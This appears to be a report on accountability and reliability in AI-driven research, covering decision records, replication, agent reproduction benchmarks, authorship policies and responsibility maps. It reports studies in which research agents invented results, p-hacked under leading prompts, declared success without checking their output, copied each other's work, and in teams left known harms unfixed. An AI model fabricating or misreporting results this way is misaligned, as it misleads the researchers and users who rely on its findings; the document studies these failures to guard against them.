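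In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*), Trattner (2026) criticises journals for having authors declare their use of AI without explaining how it affected their choices. Trattner proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. Such a record matters because AI systems now help decide what to study, and even a perfect log of an experiment does not explain why the system picked that question over others. Recording reasons at the time also prevents people from reconstructing them after they know the result.

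Software for such records already exists. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes TRACE, an open-source recorder that runs alongside an AI tool and has been used in five research projects at the University of California, Berkeley. For each choice of method it stores:

- whether a person or the AI proposed it;
- whether the proposal came unprompted or on request;
- whether the outcome was acceptance, revision or rejection.

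*DADR* (Data Analysis Decision Records) is a file format for recording the decisions that people make about an analysis, with automatic checks that the code follows them. An operator could use the same approach to check that an agent kept to its own plan, which would have caught The AI Scientist's missing tests.

A full record of a long project is too large for most readers, so the system also needs to publish something smaller. Wang and colleagues, who audited the 21 research systems, suggest a claim package in place of a document that merely looks like a paper. For the claim about depth, it would contain:

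- the claim on its own, limited to five-minute runs on that machine;
- the evidence, with links to all 58 loss figures;
- the origin of the code and data;
- failure cases, such as runs that crashed or a dataset on which the change did not help;
- known limitations and sensitivities, such as how the gain varies with training time;
- a route by which outsiders can reproduce, dispute or extend the claim.

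Where a mistake could do serious harm, Wang and colleagues would add conditions under which the system must defer its decision or ask for outside review.

The package has to stay linked to the record. Yin and colleagues point out that a package describes the end of a project, whereas a running log also preserves the abandoned branches and the decisions made along the way. A reader who doubts the list of failure cases can look up the runs behind it if software compiled the package from the log, but has only the agent's account if the agent wrote the package from memory.

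## Rerunning, reproducing and replicating a result

Outsiders can use a provenance record to repeat the work, but a successful repetition rules out only the errors it could have exposed. For example, there are three ways to repeat the work behind the claim that halving the depth setting of autoresearch's small language model lowers its loss.

| Repetition | What changes | Errors it can reveal | Errors it repeats |
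|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code on the same data | Nothing, or only the seed and the machine | Missing files, miscopied numbers and, with new seeds, a lucky run | Bugs in the code and quirks of the data |
| Reimplement the method from its written description | The code | Bugs, and steps that the description omits or gets wrong | Quirks of the data and faults in the method |
| Replicate with new data | The data, and often the place and the people | Results that held by chance or only in the original data | Faults in the design that the new study copies |

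If the agent's script mistakenly scores the model on text it was trained on, rerunning the script will produce the same misleadingly low loss. Someone who writes a new script from the description will probably separate the data properly and notice the difference. But if the result arose because the text happens to suit shallow models, the new script will give the same result, and only a test on different text will expose the problem. Researchers use "reproduce" for both rerunning and reimplementing, so a reproduction rate means little unless the reader knows which was done.

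New data are especially good for removing results that passed by chance. At the rates Liu measured under the 5 percent rule, Claude Opus 5.5 would accept 45 true hypotheses and 27 false ones from 1,000 candidates. Rerunning the code on the same data would leave all 72 accepted. If Opus applied the same rule to an equally large new sample, about 20 true hypotheses and one false one would pass again, raising the true share from 63 to 96 percent. However, more than half of the true hypotheses would fail the second test, so a replication should use a larger sample than the original if possible.

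### Why one success says little

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. The measure pass^*k* is the probability that *k* independent trials all succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has a pass^5, the probability of succeeding in all five independent trials, of 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Many benchmarks instead report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, which for this agent is 99.97 percent over five trials. Pass@*k* is useful when a proof checker can pick out the successful attempt, but misleading when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

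A single success is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. It takes 14 successes in a row to show that the rate is at least 80 percent. The trials also have to be on the same task. If an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 60 percent of the time on each of the others, its average success rate is 80 percent, but its average pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task, is 54 percent.

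Ríos-García and colleagues measured pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* trials of a task. When agents had to identify a molecule from its spectra or unknown ions in a solution, pass^*k* fell below 5 percent within four to six trials. If all tasks were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of roughly 47 to 61 percent per trial. Giving the agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run hardly helped. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

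Liu repeated runs with newer models on 40 of the simulated return series, 20 with no signal and 20 with a weak signal. Each agent analysed each series three times.

| | All three verdicts agree, no signal | All three verdicts agree, weak signal | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% |
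| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | 47% |

Liu gives the last column only for the commercial agents, but Qwen's figure can be calculated from the other two columns. It is close to the 50 percent that coin tosses would produce.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. At a fixed signal strength, differences between runs accounted for only 26 percent of the variation in Opus's verdicts. The rest came from differences between the series, and some series contained misleading patterns by chance. Running Opus again on the same series would mostly repeat the mistakes those patterns caused.

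### Different conclusions from the same data

Analysts can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents run 4,946 analyses of three datasets. Human teams had already used one of these datasets to test whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, and 20 of the 29 teams found significant evidence of bias. All agents working on a dataset received the same hypothesis and quantity to estimate, but they chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

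Another model audited the runs and rejected a third of them, some because the agent had invented its results. The remaining analyses still disagreed, and on a question about television news and political views, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. A prompt that encouraged p-hacking raised the share of supportive conclusions by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, compared with a prompt that called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had only a modest effect.

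A stated belief can have a larger effect when the agent has many results to choose from. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing views on questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. In the first round, agents with opposing views got nearly identical results. The gap between them grew as they fitted more models, and grew again when they chose which one to report. The final gap was 72 percent of that between human teams with opposing views that had analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to people's attitudes.

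Reviewers missed the problem because most of the analyses contained no obvious error. An AI reviewer passed 86 percent of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40 reports, at least two of three human experts passed 31.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) traced disagreement among agents to particular choices. They gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for a large stock fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. Each agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. The table shows three of the six features. The spread is the range containing the middle half of the agents' estimates.

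| Feature | Median change per year | Spread, all agents | Spread among agents that made the same choice | Most important choice, and share of variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −6.21% | 0.43 points | 0.003 to 0.11 points | Logarithms or plain values, 88% |
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 points | 0.11 to 0.25 points | Dollars or shares, 95% |
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 points | 1.45 to 2.73 points | Absolute or signed measure, 17% |

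The disagreement about trading volume is easy to resolve because volume in dollars and volume in shares are different quantities. The claim has to be about one or the other, and an average of the two would not describe either. The disagreement about market efficiency is harder to resolve, because no single choice explains much of the spread in results. Among agents that used one common measure, the median result was positive when they used absolute values and negative when they used signed values.

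AI peer review left the spread almost unchanged. The agents converged after they saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence. The agents also tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had in a similar study, so the spread among agents probably understates the real uncertainty.

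### Reporting the spread

An experiment with many analysts used to be a major undertaking. The human study that Gao and Xiao imitated took about 27 person-years, whereas their own took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. A research system can therefore report a distribution of conclusions for any important claim that depends on data analysis:

1. Fix the quantity that every analyst has to estimate.
2. Give the data to fresh agents and keep them apart. In trial runs without isolation, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied each other's output.
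3. Exclude invalid analyses under rules written before anyone sees the estimates.
4. Report how many agents ran, how many analyses the rules excluded, the median estimate and the spread.
5. Report the share of analyses that agree on the direction of the effect, and the share that pass the rejection rule.
6. Name the choice that moves the result most.
7. Publish the prompts, as Bertran and colleagues recommend, since a change of prompt can change the conclusion.

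Listing the defensible analysis choices once takes less work than waiting for many agents to find them by chance. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the choices, another rejects invalid ones before any estimates exist, a third runs every remaining combination and a fourth checks the code. They applied it to ten published studies from a management journal. The system recomputed the original estimates in all ten, so a rerun alone would not have revealed a problem. But the share of valid analyses in which a published conclusion kept both its direction and its statistical significance ranged from 0 to 78 percent.

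That share depends on which analyses an AI validator admits, and it is not the probability that a conclusion is true. Losing significance is also different from finding the opposite effect. In one study, every valid analysis agreed on the direction of the effect, though only 30 percent were significant. In another, only 22 percent agreed on the direction, which is a much more serious warning.

Miao and colleagues propose the *m*-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, they have agents carry out and log many analyses, then count how many give a result at least that extreme. If 6 of 200 do, *m* is 0.03. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 200 would cost about $336.

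If the human teams in the immigration study had reported typical analyses, about 5 percent of their results would have had an *m*-value below 0.05, but 13.5 percent did. An analyst should justify the choice of analysis when the value is low, although a low value does not prove the result wrong, since an unusual analysis may be the best one. The estimate also relies on agents to produce the comparison, so it misses whatever they overlook.

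### How well agents reproduce published work

If agents could reliably repeat published work, one agent could check another's findings. How often they succeed depends heavily on the materials they are given. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older benchmark in which agents rerun code already known to work. Its own benchmark uses 100 machine learning papers from 2025 and whatever the researchers released with them. An agent has to recover one number, chosen in advance, and a separate model checks the logs instead of relying on the agent's report.

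*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covers 93 papers from fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, where agents have to operate specialised simulation software. The evaluators delete the agent's results, rerun its program from scratch and score only what this run produces. Full success requires more than 90 percent of the marks. *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes OmniQ, in which agents try to rebuild figures from papers in computational quantum science.

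| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Best agent tested | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM | Paper, code, data and trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| RECLAIM | Paper, code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| RECLAIM | Paper and data, but no code | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |
| PaperBenchX | Paper, task description and simulation software | GPT-6 Astra | 14% |
| OmniQ | Paper and task description, after experts corrected errors | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% |

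The RECLAIM figures probably understate what agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models that were not among the strongest available and ran each once per paper. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, fully reproduced 8 percent of the PaperBenchX tasks and about 85 percent of the OmniQ tasks, so differences between models cannot explain the gap between those two benchmarks. OmniQ's tasks were designed to need no more than about a day of computing, and experts had removed the contradictions from them. PaperBenchX requires specialised software and typically applies about 38 criteria to each task. Neither score predicts how an agent will do on a new kind of task.

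Agents are weakest at checking their own results. In PaperBenchX they earned on average 63 percent of the marks for building the model and 62 percent for running it, but only 43 percent for showing that the output supported the claim. The most common error in RECLAIM was to write the whole method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used on average only 29 percent of their computing allowance, so most agents gave up or declared success well before it ran out.

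Du and colleagues added a critic that compares each intermediate result with the paper, and a memory of corrections from earlier failures. Together, these raised the success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 68 to 85 percent. The critic rejected more than half of the intermediate results. The system still relied on people, because an expert approved every addition to its memory.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that newer papers are harder for agents to replicate, and suggests that one reason is that the models' training data contained less about them. The same problem could affect a research system's own findings, since no model's training data would contain anything about them.

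A failed reproduction is informative only if the agent usually succeeds on sound work. Suppose one claim in five is unsound and the agent appears to reproduce 5 percent of unsound claims. If it reproduces 93 percent of sound claims, a failure raises the probability that the claim is unsound from 20 to 77 percent. If it reproduces 41 percent of them, a failure raises the probability only to 29 percent.

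### Errors in 60 quantum papers

OmniQ reduced this ambiguity by comparing many agents. Before correcting anything, it gave 60 papers to eight combinations of model and software. An auditing agent then searched 3,376 verdicts for requirements that different agents, including the strongest, all failed to meet. It flagged 19 papers for further investigation, and experts confirmed problems in 18.

The experts sorted the problems into three levels:

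- **Level I** covers missing or inconsistent details that the released code or an expert can supply. One paper on correcting errors in quantum computers stated that its machine learning method considered one feature at each split of the data, but the code used all of them. Agents that followed the text lost the method's reported advantage, and following the code restored it.
- **Level II** covers local errors or gaps that cause a discrepancy but leave the main conclusion recoverable. One paper reported a clustering score of about 0.59 where the agents obtained 0.29, because the paper left out two steps of the procedure. The trend that the paper described still held.
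- **Level III** covers contradictions that experts could not resolve. A figure on quantum machine learning reported a variance of 0.49 for a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. Such a quantity cannot have a variance above 0.25. The code had computed the variance of something else, and rerunning it did not recover the published values either.

Only one paper was at Level III, so the 18 correct alarms do not mean that 18 papers were false. Some of the repairs changed the benchmark's requirements, for example by limiting computation. The result is still encouraging for automated checking, because only one of the 19 alarms was false. But the experts reviewed only flagged papers, so nobody knows how many problems the agents missed. Agents that tend to miss the same kinds of error could all reproduce a mistake without flagging it.

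The Level I case also shows that a rerun is not enough, because the released code would have passed one. Only agents working from the text could reveal that the code implemented a different method from the one the text described.

### Replication in human science

Human researchers also have trouble repeating published work. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies with new participants and reported in 2015 that 36 percent of the replications produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. A similar project in experimental economics, published in 2016, replicated 11 of 18 results, or 61 percent.

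These rates can't serve as a human baseline for the benchmarks, because the psychologists and economists collected new data to test whether the claims were true, whereas the benchmarks mostly assume that the paper is right and test the agent. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a closer comparison, a long effort to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without the original code, which succeeded for 162 of them (64 percent). Agents managed at most 15 percent on the equivalent part of RECLAIM, though they used weaker models and had one attempt each and a fixed budget.

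A failed replication does not prove the original claim false, because the new study may be too small or its conditions may differ. Still, the figures from human research show that a published result can be too unreliable to build on. A research system that uses the literature should replicate the published results it depends on most, as it would replicate its own.

### How much repetition a claim needs

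Repetition is worth its cost when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *q* is the probability that the claim is wrong, *r* is the probability that this kind of repetition would expose the error, *L* is the loss if nobody notices and *C* is the cost of repeating the work. The loss grows with every later experiment that depends on the claim.

A system might accept the claim that a smaller batch size lowers the loss when the probability that the claim is wrong is 37 percent, as it was for hypotheses that Opus accepted under the 5 percent rule. Repeating the 58 runs with new training and test data takes about five hours, and a false claim would fail this replication about 98 percent of the time. The replication is therefore worthwhile once more than about 14 hours of later work depend on the claim, since 0.37 × 0.98 × 14 is just over 5. A rerun with the same seeds, however quick, would not be worthwhile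 for this purpose because it cannot expose a lucky result. The replication would also reject a real gain of 0.028 about one time in five, so the system should run a larger test after a narrow failure before it drops the claim.

Operators will rarely know these quantities precisely, but they can set a minimum according to what will depend on the claim.

| What will depend on the claim | Minimum repetition |
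|---|---|
| The next trial in the same search | Rerun with a new seed |
| Later experiments in the same project | Rerun from a clean copy, then replicate with new data under a rule fixed in advance |
| A publication, or work by other groups | Add a reimplementation by an agent that has not seen the code, and report the spread across several analysts |
| A decision that could cause serious harm | Add a replication by a separate organisation that collects its own data |

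The checks needed can depend on the kind of claim. A formal proof needs a second proof checker instead of new data. New data for a laboratory result should come from fresh samples, because remeasuring a contaminated sample repeats the error. If new data cannot exist, as with a single historical event, the system can still report how much the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis, and should claim only what nearly all valid analyses support.

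## Assigning responsibility for accepted and rejected findings

When a replication shows that an accepted finding is false, somebody has to explain the error, warn the people who relied on the finding and perhaps pay for the damage. Accountability consists of several such duties, some of which a research system can take on more easily than others.

| Part of accountability | Could a research system do it now? | Could it with new institutions? |
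|---|---|---|
| Explaining a finding | Largely, if a reliable record backs up its account | Yes |
| Answering challenges | In part; it can rerun an analysis or supply data | Yes, if someone funds it and keeps it running for years |
| Correcting or withdrawing a finding | In its own database, but not in a journal | Yes, if journals accept its requests |
| Compensating for harm | No, because it owns nothing | Yes, with legal status and money or insurance |
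| Being open to sanction | No; shutting it down mainly costs its operator | Perhaps, if courts could seize its funds or stop it |
| Being open to blame | No, on the usual view of blame | No; this depends on what the system is |

People currently handle the parts of taking responsibility for findings that an AI system could handle only with new institutions. In the dispute over the viral enzyme system ART, for example, CNN asked Anthropic for a response, although the company credited the discovery to Claude.

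### The argument that research agents cannot be authors

Science usually attaches accountability to authorship. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, published in *Frontiers in Genetics*, argue that research agents cannot be authors:

1. An author must be morally responsible for the work, because someone has to answer for it if the data turn out to be unreliable or fabricated.
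2. To be morally responsible for an act, one must have caused it, have had a duty concerning it and be a moral agent.
3. A moral agent understands its duties and is motivated from within to act on them.
4. Current research agents cause results, but they have neither this understanding nor this motivation.
5. They therefore cannot be morally responsible for the work, so they cannot be its authors.

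The paper compares an AI agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent is morally responsible, having had a duty to supervise and being able to understand that duty. Resnik and colleagues add that authors must consent to publication, which only a moral agent can do.

The paper bases step 4 on a lack of evidence that agents have a body, consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history or emotions such as guilt. Some philosophers require less for moral agency, and Resnik and colleagues accept that the matter is controversial and that future systems might qualify. They argue that authorship should still depend on what agents are like now, just as an eight-year-old's future adulthood does not entitle the child to vote today.

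Resnik and colleagues' authorship rule can leave a paper without an eligible author. If an agent does nearly all the work and a scientist only reads the draft, neither qualifies. They would require the scientist to contribute more, preferably from the start, or failing that, by auditing the data, proposing another interpretation or reproducing an experiment. These steps could improve the paper, but a scientist might also do them only to qualify as an author.

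The paper gives scientists who use research agents three duties:

- **Oversight.** They should direct the agent clearly and stay involved throughout, as if they were supervising a graduate student who will make mistakes.
- **Disclosure.** They should describe what the agent contributed and give its name, model and version.
- **Accountability after publication.** They should answer questions, share data and code, correct or retract the paper if necessary, and respond to allegations of misconduct.

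The third duty covers misconduct by the agent, such as inventing data. United States regulations allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intent. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing the output. They note, however, that such a case would be unprecedented and that scientists need guidance on how to tell recklessness from negligence.

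Taken literally, this standard would make it reckless to let any system accept findings without a person's review. However, Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, note that a laboratory validates an analyser against reference standards and then does not recheck it at every use. They add that this works because the analyser has a fixed task, whereas a research agent receives a new one each time. The comparison therefore supports relying on a validated test for one kind of claim, but not relying on an agent that chooses its own questions and methods. Resnik and colleagues allow that routine work such as molecular screening may one day be highly automated.

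### What journals require

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the committee sets four criteria, all of which an author must meet:

- contributing substantially to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically;
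- approving the final version;
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved.

A research system can already do the work described in the first two authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which cover contributing to the research and drafting or reviewing the paper. The committee excludes chatbots from authorship because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". It also expects one person, the corresponding author, to respond to criticism and requests for data after publication.

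ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, hiding the use of AI may count as misconduct in some circumstances, and authors may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. The second rule limits how far other researchers can build on a finding that exists only in a report written by a research system.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, also argues that AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements because they are not legal entities. It holds human authors fully responsible for a paper, including the parts an AI tool produced.

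The large publishers agree about authorship but differ on how much of the research AI may do. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* reserve authorship for people because its duties "can only be attributed to and performed by humans". They allow AI in research methods if the authors name the tool, version and developer and describe its use in a reproducible way. A summary of Springer Nature's rules, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), calls human accountability "non-transferable", bars authors from assigning accountability to AI, and states that AI "must not determine conclusions, evaluations, or decisions". A system that accepts its own findings determines conclusions, so a person would have to evaluate and adopt a finding before submitting it to one of these journals.

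### The case for giving AI systems a formal role

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that AI systems cannot answer for a paper but argues that many human authors cannot either. In a large medical study, one author may understand only the statistics and another only the patients at one hospital. Sometimes nobody understands both the overall result and how every part contributes to it. Applied strictly, the ICMJE's fourth criterion would exclude many people whom medical journals now list. Levy sees three options:

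| Option | Effect on people | Effect on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Drop accountability as a criterion | Current authors remain | Some would qualify |
| Require accountability for the whole paper | Many current authors lose that status | None qualify |
| Require accountability only for one's own contribution | Nearly all current authors remain | None qualify |

Levy shows that authorship often fails to identify someone who can answer for the whole work. But only the first option would admit AI systems as authors, because it separates credit from accountability. A journal would therefore still need someone to answer for the paper.

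Levy also considers a looser reading of the ICMJE's rule, under which an author need only be able to set up procedures for investigating problems. He finds this too weak a requirement for authorship, because a research coordinator who did none of the science could meet it. But such a coordinator could be very useful for accountability, because a research system needs someone who can order an investigation and act on the result, whether or not that person deserves credit for the discovery.

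A more radical proposal would make the system itself answerable. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI system could then have some duties of a legal person without the right to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and hear a case against the ship itself. If the owner does not appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. The rule exists because ships can do great harm while their owners are far away or hidden behind other companies, not because anyone thinks ships are conscious. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent caused harm, a court could seize its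 funds or stop its software.

Sanctioning an AI system can compensate a victim even if the system feels no guilt, which answers part of the argument from moral agency. But the sanction works only if the system has assets to seize. An agent with $10,000 in its account cannot pay for a mistake that costs $1 million, and an operator could use such an agent to avoid paying. Resnik and colleagues also expect companies to seek this kind of protection. A law could require the agent to carry insurance, but most research systems have an operator whom a court can find, and making that operator pay is simpler.

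Some venues already accept AI systems as contributors. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) describes aiXiv, a platform for AI-generated research, and AgentRxiv, where agents post papers and build on each other's work. It also cites Project Rachel, in which an AI identity published more than a dozen papers and received citations, and a journal editor invited it to review a manuscript. These cases show that an AI system can take part in scientific publishing, but they don't show who would correct its papers.

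### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they control the machine and can predict what it will do. If a machine learns from experience, it may act in ways that neither could predict or prevent. Blaming the maker or operator then seems unfair, but the machine cannot bear the blame either.

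Resnik and colleagues reply that it would be morally indefensible for nobody to be responsible, so the people who use research agents must be. This settles who should be responsible, but it does not show that those people did anything wrong. Most parts of accountability don't require fault, so the gap mainly concerns blame. An operator can agree in advance to explain findings, answer challenges, withdraw errors and pay for harm, whoever was at fault. Strict liability law already makes some parties pay for harm without proof of fault.

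Even there it is smaller than it first appears, because an operator who cannot predict a particular mistake can still measure how often mistakes occur. In the earlier example based on Liu's error rates, 27 of the 72 hypotheses that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted were false. The operator could have known that roughly a third of the accepted hypotheses would be false, though not which ones. It would be fair to blame an operator who never measured the error rate, or who measured it and still presented all 72 as established.

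A company can't close the gap by having a person sign every finding if that person has too little time to check them. Someone who signs 500 findings in a 40-hour week has less than five minutes for each, and evaluators of The AI Scientist needed hours to check just one of its efficiency claims. Lotz and Wenzel argue that only people who are able to check a result can bear responsibility for it. They point out that agents' traces are usually too long for a person to review, and that people tend to confirm an automated decision instead of questioning it. Critics can blame someone who signs 500 findings a week, but that person is accountable only in name and the signature does little to prevent errors.

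A person in this position can still honestly vouch for more limited claims, namely that the operator measured the system's error rates, that the record is complete and that they have the power to stop a finding. When they examine a result, they should form their own opinion before seeing the system's verdict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, notes that a reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it.

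Ghanem argues that technical tools can replace some of the independent checking that people do, but that people must still decide what a system should achieve, remain accountable for it and be able to halt it. Current governance rules do not allow anyone to delegate accountability, so removing that requirement would depend on new rules rather than better models.

### Responsibility maps and identifiers

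A responsibility map assigns each duty before anything goes wrong, according to who controls a part of the process and what they can reasonably foresee. A map for a research system might look like this:

| Party | Controls | Can foresee | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model and its updates | Weaknesses that appear across many users | Publish known weaknesses and announce changes |
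| Operator | The tasks, tests, budget and record | Error rates on cases with known answers | Measure those rates, withdraw errors, pay for retests |
| Supplier of a validator | The test or proof checker | Cases that the validator handles badly | State its limits and report bugs to users |
| Person who signs | Whether the system accepts a finding | Problems that the record shows in the time available | Stop doubtful findings and answer challenges |
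| Later user | How much to rely on the finding | The consequences in their own setting | Check the finding before a costly decision |

Such a map is useful because many parties may contribute to a piece of research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) expects people and agents at different institutions to delegate tasks to one another, and calls for infrastructure that tracks accountability and liability through each delegation. Without it, each institution could claim that an error arose elsewhere.

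Vidal and Monperrus propose something simpler, an identifier for each AI contributor called AICID, modelled on the permanent ORCID identifiers for human researchers. A public record gives the AI system's name, underlying model and version, and links to the ORCID of at least one human operator, who must log in to authorise it. If a paper turns out to contain fabricated data, a journal can follow the link to that operator. Journals that don't accept AI authors could also use the identifier to reject their papers. AICID is still an early prototype.

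An identifier gives a critic someone to contact, but it does not show what that person controlled or could have known. If a student started the agent and a company designed its faulty test, both could be partly responsible, but the record might list only the student. A map of duties divides responsibility more fairly, but the parties have to agree on it beforehand, and outsiders may never see it. The two work well together because a critic can use the identifier to find an operator who has the map.

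Resnik and colleagues, who suggest identifiers for tracking errors, and Vidal and Monperrus both recognise that it is hard to say when an updated system becomes a different one. Under AICID, the operator decides, and may keep one identifier across several models. If one of those models later proves faulty, only the model versions in the provenance record will show which findings it produced.

### When several agents share the work

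Dividing work among agents can also leave a task that no agent performs. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers measured which goal the programs fell short of.

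With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points with two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore cannot predict the size of the gap from a model's general ability or from its results on another task.

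Team members often did their own part without testing the whole program. When they noticed that it would miss patients, they were less likely to fix it than an agent working alone. Across the five models, teams scored 24 points lower on average than single agents. The difference fell to 17 points when the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program and discovered the harm, and to 4 points when they also accounted for whether an agent had tried to fix it. Failing to act on a known problem therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as failing to look for one.

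Reviewing one another's code did not reliably help the eight programmers close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Naming one of them safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. On the sepsis task, this raised the average score by 26 points over an ordinary team, although the effect was uneven on two models. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

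The evidence is limited, since all five models were Claude models and none of the tasks was scientific research. The Claude model that labelled the agents' behaviour was told how each run had ended, which may have affected its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Still, a research system could easily have the same problem. If one agent prepares the data, another trains the model and a third writes the report, all three may do their jobs correctly while nobody checks whether the report's claim follows from the data. An operator can make one agent responsible for that check and give it the power to block the claim.

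The experiment studied agents' behavior and does not show that a lead agent can take over human accountability. The lead did not have to answer to outsiders, pay for harm or face a sanction. But given the study's results, an operator who now divides a pipeline among agents without testing the whole can hardly claim that the resulting errors were unforeseeable. The researchers did not test human supervisors, but they cite a long tradition of research on people, including classic experiments in which bystanders were less likely to help in an emergency when others were present. A simple precaution is to name one person for each consequential finding and give that person the authority to stop it.

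### Withdrawing a finding that others depend on

Suppose a system accepts the claim that a smaller batch size lowers a language model's loss in five-minute training runs, and five later findings depend on it. Two months later, a replication with new text fails. The operator discovers that the script for the smaller batch size scored the model partly on its training text. The gain disappears with a corrected script.

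| Later finding | How it depends on the false one | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A. With the smaller batch, a higher learning rate lowers the loss | Used the same faulty script | Suspend and retest |
| B. The smaller batch and a shallower network together make the best recipe | Counts the false gain as evidence | Withdraw |
| C. The smaller batch helps because it allows more training steps | Explains an effect that did not exist | Withdraw |
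| D. The smaller batch uses less memory | The false finding prompted the experiment, but the memory readings are separate | Keep, with a note |
| E. Recipe B would cut a partner company's computing bill by 10 percent | Relies on B | Withdraw and warn the partner |

Anyone may discover the error, including an outside critic, but the operator has a duty to look for errors and to provide an address where critics can report them. A program can then search the provenance record for affected findings. It has to follow shared code as well as links between claims, because A never cited the false gain as evidence and a search of the links alone would miss it. The program should flag D for inspection and immediately suspend A, B, C and E, so that no agent builds on them while people investigate.

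A named person with authority over the record should make the final decision on a finding within a set time. The agent that produced the finding can present evidence but should not decide, because it may repeat its mistake. Withdrawing a finding does not mean that its opposite is true. Recipe B may still be good for some other reason, but the system no longer has evidence that it is.

The operator marks the finding as withdrawn in the record and gives the reason. The notice also has to reach copies outside the record, such as notes in an agent's memory or another laboratory's database. If a journal published the finding, the corresponding author requests a correction, or a retraction if the main conclusion depended on it. The partner company needs a direct warning because it may be about to spend money on recipe B.

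**Paying.** The operator pays for the roughly ten hours of computing time needed to retest the original claim and A. If the partner has already spent $30,000 changing its software, the map assigns that loss to the operator first, because the operator controlled the script and scoring a model on its own training text is a well-known mistake. The partner might bear part of the loss if it knew that the evidence came only from five-minute runs. If a supplier's testing software caused the error and the supplier had hidden a known bug, the operator could try to recover the money from the supplier. Contracts and local law would decide the actual amounts, none of which the research system could pay, since it has no money.

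### Keeping rejected hypotheses on record

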